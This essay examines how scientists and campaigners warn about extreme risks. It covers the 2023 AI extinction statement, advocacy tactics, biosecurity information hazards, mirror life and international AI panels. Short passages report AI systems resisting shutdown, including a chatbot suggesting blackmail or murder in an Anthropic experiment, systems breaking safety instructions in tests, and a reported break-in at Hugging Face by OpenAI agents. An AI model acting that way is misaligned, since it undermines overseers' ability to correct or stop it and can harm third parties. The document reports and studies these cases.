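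O'Brien (2023), in *Experts*, reported for the Associated Press that the leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign the letter and rejected a voluntary pause. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, quoted the OpenAI chief's complaint that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". No laboratory paused. Musk launched his own AI company that July, according to Time's article *Dan Hendrycks*. The letter made the danger front-page news, but its demand was so specific that everybody could see it had not been met.

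The other appeal of that spring began when David Krueger, a computer scientist then at Cambridge, proposed a statement. Krueger later told Canadian members of parliament that for most of his time in the field human extinction had been a taboo subject, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, wrote the statement, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. The center released the statement, a single sentence of 22 words, on 30 May.

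Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that the organisers showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely. It then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also lists professors from Chinese universities among the signatories, and notes that nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

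The statement visibly changed what officials would discuss, though it added to a shift that ChatGPT had started. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully", and in November he hosted the Bletchley Park summit. He had already met the heads of the AI companies before the statement came out. A White House research plan also mentioned existential risk, a few months after the president's press secretary had laughed at a question about it. Supporters credited the statement for this change, but the White House had published the plan a week earlier.

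The statement also gave people a credential to cite. One signatory, commenting on *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, says they show the text and selected names in almost every talk they give to officials, charities and business leaders.

### What 22 words say and leave out

The sentence begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and its broad wording makes it easier to sign. "Mitigating" could mean anything from a research grant to a ban. The sentence gives no probability for the risk, so people who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can sign it, and so can people who put it at one in two. "A global priority" leaves open who should act and what they should give up. The rest of the sentence places AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", without claiming that AI is the worst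 of them.

Hendrycks gave his reasons for this in several interviews. He told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks and remedies, and that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". He told Meyer that in a longer text "people might object to small details". Meyer suspected that the missing details also attracted company leaders, because the sentence made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. (Critics have since built this into a wider charge that the companies profit from fear.)

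The statement's vagueness led to misunderstandings. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, then found newspapers reporting that AI threatened humanity with extinction. Within days, Schneier (2023) explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not believe this. He had taken the statement to mean that AI was a risk of the same order as pandemics and nuclear war, worth serious attention but no panic. He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. Campaigners have also read more into the statement than it contains. *Extinction from AI*, a page by the British campaign group ControlAI, says the signatories warned of an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". They had said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside reducing the risk of nuclear war, which is a weaker claim about how likely or how bad either is.

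A statement that gives no argument can also do little to persuade an expert who doubts the risk. In *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, the AI educator Andrew Ng wrote that he respected some of the signatories but still wanted someone to explain how AI would cause extinction.

Climate change is the obvious omission from the statement. The comparison to nuclear war is at least partly explained in Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*, where Hendrycks compared the competition between AI companies to the nuclear arms race and hoped for a similar response, "like international agreements or regulation". The drafters do not seem to have explained publicly why they left climate change out, but readers of the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, soon suggested reasons. One argued that AI is more like pandemics and nuclear weapons,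 since fewer actors are involved and the disaster might be abrupt. Another expected that including climate change would draw attacks from both sides in the United States, because the left would think the signatories did not care enough about the climate and the right would decide that AI risk was just as fake. A third would have included it, arguing that governments at least take climate change seriously but neglect pandemics and nuclear war, so asking them to treat AI like those two was not asking for much.

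The political explanation for leaving out climate change is more convincing than the scientific one. Climate change is a poor example of an extinction risk, which gives the scientific explanation some support. But the sentence calls pandemics and nuclear war only "societal-scale" risks, without saying that they could end humanity, and climate change is easily a societal-scale risk too.

The statement did not mention climate change, but both a signatory and a critic brought it up. Bill McKibben, whose *The End of Nature* (1989) was an early popular warning about warming, signed the statement and told O'Brien that the failure to heed climate warnings 35 years earlier was a reason to think AI through in time. A critic quoted in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* objected to putting AI "on the same level as climate change and pandemics".

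Members of the public made the same connection. Survey researchers found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the sentence and 26 per cent disagreed. They then put it to a new sample, in which 31 per cent disagreed, and asked people to explain their answers in their own words. They sorted the objectors' explanations by theme, and one explanation could fall under several.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of objectors |
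|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

People often named climate change as a more important problem. Among objectors younger than the median age, 43 per cent gave this kind of answer, compared with 28 per cent of older ones. The age comparison was exploratory, and the analysis rests on a few hundred answers. People are also poor judges of why they believe things, so removing a stated objection might not change anyone's mind. Still, few objectors found the idea absurd, and many were objecting to AI being ranked with nuclear war. Someone who rejects that ranking may still be willing to see governments regulate AI. The comparison with nuclear war made the sentence sound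 serious but probably reduced agreement with it, though the researchers did not test a version without it.

### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. The ban would last until there was strong public support for the work and broad scientific consensus that it could proceed "safely and controllably". The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

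The preamble uses almost the same words as the one from 2023. The earlier statement was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures "take some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously", and the later one was meant to do the same for those who "oppose a rush to superintelligence". The heads of the leading AI companies signed only the earlier statement. No major government has adopted the ban that the later one calls for. The later statement also doesn't specify who would decide whether a scientific consensus existed, a job that the IPCC does for climate change. It did show that opposition to superintelligence cuts across party lines in a way that American concern about the climate no longer does.

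### Officials, readers and viewers

People who agree about the danger have disagreed for years about whom to warn and how plainly. They have followed roughly three strategies, and some groups use more than one.

For about a decade, most of the effort went into persuading elites. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants to do this, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, April 2026). The money trained people who later worked in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. An academic who used to present the Cambridge centre to officials and industry described the preferred language as "responsible innovation". The speaker starts by supporting progress, says that AI and synthetic biology will do some wonderful things, and presents research on the worst outcomes as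 a kind of insurance policy. Talk of "astronomical stakes" tends to put listeners off, perhaps more so in Europe, because it sounds grandiose.

This approach can become concealment. *An onion strategy for AGI discussion* proposed arranging the claims in layers, with the mildest on the outside for general audiences and the stranger ones further in. One reader replied that people recognise bait and switch, and that hiding the parts that look weird "just looks fraudulent". Other campaigners have accused colleagues of lying by publicly recommending voluntary company policies while privately thinking there is more than a one-in-ten chance that everyone will die.

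Quiet work has achieved the most in building institutions. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Krueger spent six months helping to establish it. He left early in 2024 and, according to Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, has since described many of the methods as "silly" and "BS". He now runs Evitable, which campaigns for enforceable international limits on what AI systems can do, and he has suggested that the surest way to stop the AI race would be to stop making advanced AI chips.

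The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley has chosen to be blunt. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little, and wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large AI training runs. In 2024 MIRI put public communication and policy ahead of technical research. Its president, Nate Soares, said he was far more focused on "awareness raising" than on research, according to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). In September 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller.

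In *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a commentator summarizes the argument behind the title. Developers will build AI that is better than humans and pursues goals on its own, those goals will not match human goals closely enough, and disaster will follow. The argument does not depend on how fast AI progresses or how it takes over. This makes it easy to repeat, but the conclusion depends on the claim that the goals will not match, and the title is far more certain than most experts accept, including most of those who signed in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the title is true, so to them a softer one would have been dishonest.

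*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* also suggests that officials find long reports harder to dismiss than open letters. Its example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of runaway AI progress with data, appendices and footnotes. Vice President J. D. Vance said he had read it. A long report has room to persuade someone who is prepared to read it. Hendrycks had a different purpose and wanted a short text because it would be easier to sign.

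Since 2025, several groups have paid online creators to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects of this kind and planned to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley trained about a dozen creators, some of whom had made videos about romance novels or climate change. It required 60 per cent of their output during the fellowship to be about AI's effects on society.

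View counts measure how many people a video reached, but they are weak evidence of what viewers believe. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public still ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Sponsors also give up some control of the message. Hank Green, the host behind SciShow, read the 2023 sentence aloud in a video that directed viewers to ControlAI, but left out the word "extinction". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

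The platforms reward alarm as well. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI dangers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and it then drew 10 million views. The murder detail was real and came from deep in the company's paper, but he picked it because it was the most frightening one available.

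Besides addressing viewers, ControlAI briefs legislators individually. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

### Advice on how to talk

The groups' guides for supporters are calmer than their campaigns. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* and ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* both tell people to listen first, start with what the other person already cares about, avoid jargon, admit uncertainty and offer something constructive. The Center wants speakers to say "human extinction" instead of "existential risk", and "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "alignment". It also suggests connecting AI risk to familiar worries. For example, a person who fears unemployment may really fear losing control over their own life, which is close to what the researchers fear for everyone.

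The two guides recommend different sources of authority. The Center recommends a personal story about how the speaker became concerned. ControlAI recommends quoting the people who build the technology, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Such quotations are hard for a sceptic to dismiss, but they make the case depend on executives whom the same campaigners accuse of recklessness. ControlAI's *The Race to AGI*, written for a general audience, calls those executives and their allies a "tiny minority" endangering everyone "for their delusions".

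ControlAI also compares AI to climate change, which the 2023 drafters avoided doing. In its model script, it says that climate change "became an existential threat" because people developed powerful technologies without understanding their effects. This might persuade a listener who already fears for the climate, but it overstates the climate science and invites American conservatives to associate AI with a subject that many of them already distrust.

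Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who helps to train creators, is more direct than either guide. He practised on strangers in bars, airports and taxis, and found that they wanted to hear more when he told them, "I think we might all die." The Center advises against hyperbole and against opening with existential risk. Ladish would answer that he is not exaggerating, since this is what he thinks. The strangers' interest is weak evidence that he convinced them. Neither guide cites any test of its advice, though experimenters have since tested some of these messages.

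Both groups want frightened listeners to leave with some hope. One reassurance in the Center's guide, that the US AI Safety Institute tests major models before release, quickly became dated. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

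## How biologists decide what to say in public

People who warn about AI choose between mild and blunt language mostly by judging which will persuade their audience. Biologists also worry that a vivid account of how a disease could kill millions may reach someone who wants to do that. Since the 1970s, they have tried holding a closed conference, giving private briefings, asking journals to withhold results and, in 2024, warning openly about an organism that nobody can yet make.

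### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) distinguished several kinds of information hazard, or true information that could cause harm if it spread. One example is the genetic sequence of a lethal germ. An idea alone can also be dangerous, because a capable person who learns that something is possible may work out how to do it.

The risk from public warnings is mostly what Bostrom called an attention hazard. An attacker has many ways to do harm and has to guess which are worth pursuing. Experts who say publicly which weapon they fear most help him choose, even if every fact they mention is already published.

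Keeping quiet can also backfire. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) describe a case from biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. In 2013, scientists who thought they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise published the discovery but withheld the genetic sequence. This left few laboratories able to work on a treatment and made it harder to correct what turned out to be a false alarm. When other laboratories eventually obtained samples, their tests contradicted the claim about antitoxins.

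Lewis and colleagues think the right choice depends on who the likely attackers are. A state with a weapons laboratory probably knows the easy ideas already, so publishing them adds little risk and helps defenders. But even an easy idea may be worth keeping quiet if the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never think of it themselves, and a warning on television reaches them as well as states.

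### The al-Qaeda message

Lewis and colleagues write that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. This is the standard example of a warning that inspired an attacker, and the evidence for it is mostly one message.

Late in 2001 Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter in Kabul, bought two computers that thieves had taken from al-Qaeda's office. According to ArtsJournal (2004), which summarised his account, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one, which held nearly a thousand documents. In April 1999 al-Zawahiri wrote to al-Qaeda's military chief that, despite the danger of such weapons, the group had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" and kept saying they were easy to make. The two men started a small weapons programme the next month.

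This is good but limited evidence, since al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the remark. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy, also gives a rival account from George Tenet, a former director of the CIA. He traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the Aum Shinrikyo cult's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda had had a committee on such weapons since the early 1990s, and in 1998 bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. So the leaders probably wanted such weapons already, and the warnings turned their attention to biology.

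Al-Zawahiri did not say which enemy he had listened to. The usual candidate is William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Someone reportedly found a photograph in Afghanistan of Cohen with the bag. The Combating Terrorism Center treats the connection as possible, and its only source for the photograph is Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons.

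Leitenberg also thought the threat had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated". Bain and Cirincione (2006), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, welcomed his report as a corrective. If he was right, officials had told al-Qaeda that these weapons were much easier to make than they are. Al-Qaeda's programme began with a few thousand dollars, and the first scientist it employed reported he could not get what he needed, although a US commission later judged the programme more advanced than intelligence agencies had believed. Al-Zawahiri's message suggests that the most dangerous public claim was that the weapons were easy to make. A speaker can explain how terrible the weapons would be without making that claim.

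### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford and several colleagues then published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until a conference could consider the risks. Nobody had been harmed, and Berg admitted that the pause would delay or end some worthwhile research. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) reports that, as far as anyone can tell, scientists observed the pause.

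The conference met for three days in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. About 150 molecular biologists attended, with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist. The organisers also admitted a few journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. This let the scientists argue and change their minds without daily press coverage, while the public still got an account from people outside the field. The participants agreed that riskier experiments needed stronger containment and that some should wait. Their recommendations became the basis for regulation in the United States and, broadly, elsewhere.

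Critics have suspected ever since that the scientists were writing mild rules to head off stricter ones. The organisers also left biological warfare off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner complained that they had defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". The omission had some merit as a decision about publicity, because everyone in the room wanted to prevent accidents, and a public debate about weapons might have drawn attention to them. But rules against accidents do not stop people who mean to do harm, and in those years the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme despite having signed the treaty banning such weapons.

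The scientists could manage the press for three days but not for long afterwards. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the new DNA research at Harvard and MIT. It let the work go ahead the next year, after a panel of residents studied the question and asked for extra safeguards.

### Henderson's campaign

D. A. Henderson, who had led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, tried in the 1990s to persuade American doctors and officials to prepare for a biological attack. Soldiers, spies and police saw the subject as their responsibility, and many doctors thought that preparing for such weapons came close to condoning them. In 1998 Henderson founded a centre for civilian biodefence at Johns Hopkins University. In June 2001 the centre helped run Dark Winter, an exercise in which former senior officials responded to a simulated smallpox attack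 on the United States.

Henderson and his allies spent much of their effort on small, influential audiences. Veterans of the campaign told Schoch-Spana and colleagues that personal relationships got them a hearing in both parties. They gave politicians a short list of facts and tied each fact to the politician's own district. One of them took a bottle of harmless white powder to his talks to show how easily anthrax could pass through security. Another called Cohen's bag of sugar "transformative", referring to its effect on Americans, but the same broadcast may have caught al-Zawahiri's attention.

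An exercise for officials has an advantage over a television appearance because it presents the frightening details mainly to people who can act on them. But exercises alone had limited effect. One veteran thought the anthrax letters of 2001 had done more to raise awareness than all his work.

Some public health experts opposed the whole campaign. They argued that preparing for rare attacks took money from the fight against AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis, which were already killing large numbers of people. The physician Victor Sidel also feared that an adversary might mistake defensive preparations for offensive ones and develop new weapons in response. If he was right, careful language would not remove the hazard, because rival governments can also draw conclusions from budgets.

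### The bird-flu papers

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that he had made H5N1 bird flu contagious among laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

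In December a US government advisory board asked both journals to print the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The government could not easily go further, because American policy since 1985 had been to leave basic research unrestricted unless it was classified. The Dutch government treated publication as an export that needed a licence. Influenza researchers agreed to pause such experiments. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, and by June both papers had appeared in full.

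Opponents of publication said the papers would save an attacker much of the work of making a pandemic virus. Supporters said that people who monitor wild and farmed birds needed to know which changes to look for. Lewis and colleagues consider the argument largely unresolved, but they are firmer in criticizing its timing. By the time the board saw the papers, Fouchier had already described his result in public, and the months of controversy that followed showed everybody which kind of experiment the experts feared most. They think such a public dispute may even reward scientists who want notoriety. In their view, funders and scientists should decide what to do with dangerous results before anyone starts the experiment.

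That advice works only if somebody anticipates the result. In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated animals, raising fears that someone could do the same with smallpox. The Australian government decided that publishing was safer, partly because another group might otherwise make something similar without realising the danger. Some experts thought the paper should never have appeared, while others credited it with encouraging work on smallpox drugs by showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

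### A warning about something that does not exist

Many molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same set. Mirror life would be an organism built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They wrote that nobody should create such an organism, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence contradicted their warning. They published a long technical report with the article and asked other scientists to find mistakes in it.

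No mirror organism exists. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says the ability to make one is at least a decade away and would take large investments. The long lead time made an open warning easier to justify. The warning certainly drew attention to a possible weapon, but no terrorist could build it, and the people who most needed persuading worked in the few laboratories that might one day be able to. One of its authors, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave the project up.

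The authors' request was also easier to make than a request to slow AI, because no industry depended on mirror life. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living organism, and WHO sees few foreseeable benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity.

The warning still had critics. AAI (2025), the news service of the American Association of Immunologists, reported that an immunologist named Perrin thought it said too little about how the immune system might respond, what makes a germ harmful, and the many drugs that might work against mirror bacteria. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist and one of the 38 authors, answered that an accidental escape could devastate the world, so everyone needed to agree on how to proceed. This does not really answer the objection, which is about how likely the devastation is. WHO is more specific about drugs,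 saying that most antibiotics would not work, that new treatments for people would be extremely hard to develop, and that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

In February 2025 scientists returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the first conference, and this time the programme included biological weapons. Nearly 100 experts signed an appeal about mirror life, according to the news site ECOticias. The appeal, quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, said that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. Like the original warning, this places the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the organism.

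More meetings followed in Paris in June and in Manchester later that year. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, as a possible first step toward stronger action by governments. WHO published its advice in February 2026. In March, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, BBC Science Focus reported. The board's brief, *Mirror Life*, calls for international guardrails well before anyone can make mirror life.

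This is a fast response to a hypothetical organism, but so far it has mostly been recommendations. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at a London think tank, told The Biologist he was disappointed that no moratorium had followed immediately. Most of the scientists involved want research on mirror molecules to continue, but some of that research would also bring a mirror organism closer, and they have not agreed which steps to give up.

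The public may also confuse mirror molecules with mirror organisms. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate held by a Geneva foundation, points out that public concern has focused on the organisms, which may never exist, while the molecules already exist and show promise as medicines. It gives one to three decades as the usual estimate for creating a mirror organism. A scare that ended useful drug research would do real harm, though GESDA does not show that this has happened.

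### What the Johns Hopkins study recommends

The 2019 study by Schoch-Spana and colleagues gives the fullest advice on how to talk about extreme biological risks. The researchers work at the successor to Henderson's centre, so they were partly studying their own institution's history. In 2017 they interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries and 19 disciplines by phone, usually for 45 minutes to an hour. They asked what a global catastrophic biological risk was, how to prevent or contain one, and how to talk about it persuasively. In 2018 they held the 20 interviews about earlier warnings, of which seven covered nuclear winter, seven bioterrorism and six climate change.

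Many of the experts disliked the phrase "global catastrophic biological risk" because it was clumsy and hard to translate. One expected listeners to roll their eyes at people "in the business of the apocalypse". Others thought it sounded like a rich country's hobby, because it leaves out the diseases that already kill many people in poor countries. The researchers therefore recommend saying "pandemic", which people everywhere understand. They want speakers to use it for the certainty of another influenza pandemic, surprises such as Ebola and Zika, and the growing chance that an engineered germ will escape or that someone will release one.

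They also recommend presenting the danger as one that people can do something about. One expert thought that even bad solutions were worth offering because they start a discussion. The most common suggestion was to stress everyday benefits. For example, a laboratory network that can detect a new plague can also detect cholera, which gives a health minister a reason to pay for it this year. Several experts said that finance ministers respond more to lost jobs and output than to deaths, and that defence officials are unusually willing to think about worst cases. The researchers prefer moderate scenarios to worst cases for general use.

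The rest of the advice is about the scientists who give the warnings. They should build a network that includes poorer countries and disciplines outside medicine, publish in peer-reviewed journals before going to the press, and be open about their politics. They should not wait for unanimity, since a few critics will always disagree. When an outbreak occurs, they should be ready to explain its connection to the larger danger.

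One expert objected strongly to making the risk sound routine. This expert said that preparing for a rainy day in Florida is not the same as preparing for a hurricane, and that a catastrophe will be funded like an ordinary outbreak if it is made to sound like one. The researchers report the objection but do not adopt it.

All of this is informed opinion, and the researchers did not test any of the messages on an audience. Oddly, given the subject, none of their recommendations addresses the chance that an attacker is listening. "Pandemic" happens to carry little of that risk, because it gives an attacker almost no information.

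### Does "pandemic" hide the engineered threat?

The Johns Hopkins researchers warn that experts' habit of thinking first of natural plagues could leave society unprepared for a germ designed to do harm, yet they recommend the word "pandemic", which encourages that habit. Whether this matters depends on what the speaker is asking for. The experts said that once an outbreak has begun, the response is much the same whatever its origin, so "pandemic" is a fair word for someone who wants money for vaccines, hospitals and disease surveillance. Prevention does depend on the origin. Better hygiene on poultry farms does nothing about a careless or malicious laboratory, so a speaker who wants tighter control of risky experiments has to say at some point that people can create a pandemic.

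The mirror-life authors disregarded much of the advice. They described an extreme outcome and offered no everyday benefits. They could hardly have relied on the word "pandemic", since they feared for crops and wild animals as well as people. Within about fourteen months they had the attention of WHO and a UNESCO committee. They did follow one recommendation by offering an unusually simple solution, which was not to build mirror life. Their success is weak evidence about how the general public would respond, because the people who had to act were mainly scientists and funders, and the sacrifice was small. It does suggest that an extreme scenario need not make an expert audience give up when the remedy is clear and requires little sacrifice.

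COVID-19 arrived within a year of the study and changed what the word "pandemic" meant to people. In some ways it supported the advice. In 2017 one expert had imagined empty supermarket shelves and people unwilling to shake hands, which fairly describes the spring of 2020. Few people now need the word explained, and when WHO's member states adopted a treaty in May 2025, they called it the Pandemic Agreement.

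When people hear "pandemic", they now think of COVID-19. Most of those who caught it survived, and many remember the closed schools more vividly than the deaths. The researchers had wanted a word that would make a remote danger concrete, and "pandemic" now does. But an engineered disease could be far deadlier than COVID-19, and someone who pictures 2020 will underestimate it.

The word "pandemic" has also picked up political associations, at least in the United States. The Pew Research Center found that 87 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020 and 73 per cent in October 2023, with the steepest fall among Republicans. The surveys didn't measure reactions to the word, and confidence might have fallen whatever the disease was called. In a YouGov poll in early 2023, about two-thirds of Americans said that the virus had definitely or probably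 come from a Chinese laboratory. Scientists still dispute this, but the belief means that "pandemic" no longer suggests only a natural disease, which weakens the main objection to the word. However, an American biologist who uses the word to argue for safer laboratories may seem to be taking a side in the quarrel over COVID-19.

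## Scientific panels modelled on the climate panel

The scientists who warned about mirror life and the researchers who signed the 2023 statement on AI spoke only for themselves. An official who disliked such a warning could ignore it or find another scientist who disagreed. Climate scientists have been in a stronger position since governments began approving the IPCC's summaries. Many people who worried about AI wanted a standing body like the IPCC to turn scattered warnings into findings that governments had accepted.

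Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the IPCC, in 2018, but the United States resisted. The Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the proposal in 2020, ran projects on responsible use and never became a scientific authority. The idea returned after the release of ChatGPT. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, argued in the *Financial Times* that politicians did not understand AI well enough to regulate it. They wanted an independent body of experts to tell governments what the technology could do and what was likely to come.

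Two bodies now do roughly what the IPCC does, but no government has to accept anything they write. Government acceptance made the IPCC so useful to people giving warnings.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, the British government provides the secretariat, and 96 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated somebody to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task, and does not recommend policies. A year proved too long to wait between editions, so the writers issued two shorter updates in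 late 2025, before the second edition in February 2026. The United States took part in the first edition but declined to back the second.

According to the 2025 edition, experts widely agreed that existing systems could not escape human control, but they disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* (Milmo, 2025), in *The Guardian*, reported that opinion on human extinction varied. The 2026 edition still found that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. At a session in February, Bengio said that one big change since the first edition was the rise of AI agents that work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another,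 all under less human supervision (Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026).

On biological weapons, the first edition reported that new models could write better instructions for making pathogens than experts with doctorates could. It was unclear whether this would help a novice in a real laboratory. By the second edition, several companies could no longer rule out that it would.

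The report's contributors do not all share Bengio's fears. They include Geoffrey Hinton, but also Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly, as electricity did. This range of views makes the report hard to dismiss as the work of one side.

### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began as a recommendation from an advisory body to Secretary-General António Guterres, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. Guterres proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, with no more than two from any country. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, for terms ending in February 2029. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach. Bengio co-chairs the panel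 with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

The panel's members serve as individuals. Their job is to record where scientists agree and disagree, without telling governments what to do. The panel reaches its findings independently, and the UN does not review or approve them. Members must broadly agree with the findings but do not have to endorse every point.

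Governments argued about this independence when they designed the panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* includes an account by Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries. His side wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everybody wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms. The founding resolution did not specify how the panel would set its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, an assembly of member governments sets these rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

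By late September 2026 the panel had published two documents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. Most of the report covers subjects other than catastrophe, including jobs, farming, child safety and the thousands of languages that AI systems handle badly. The panel found that the risk of losing control of AI grows as people give AI agents more freedom to act, and that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

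The panel listed biological misuse among the questions it could not yet answer with confidence. It accepted that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make and use an engineered germ, but said the extent of the risk was poorly understood. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it cannot examine whether AI would help a government's secret weapons programme.

The second document, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, appeared on 21 September and discusses the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel described how training can produce goals that nobody intended, and reviewed safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

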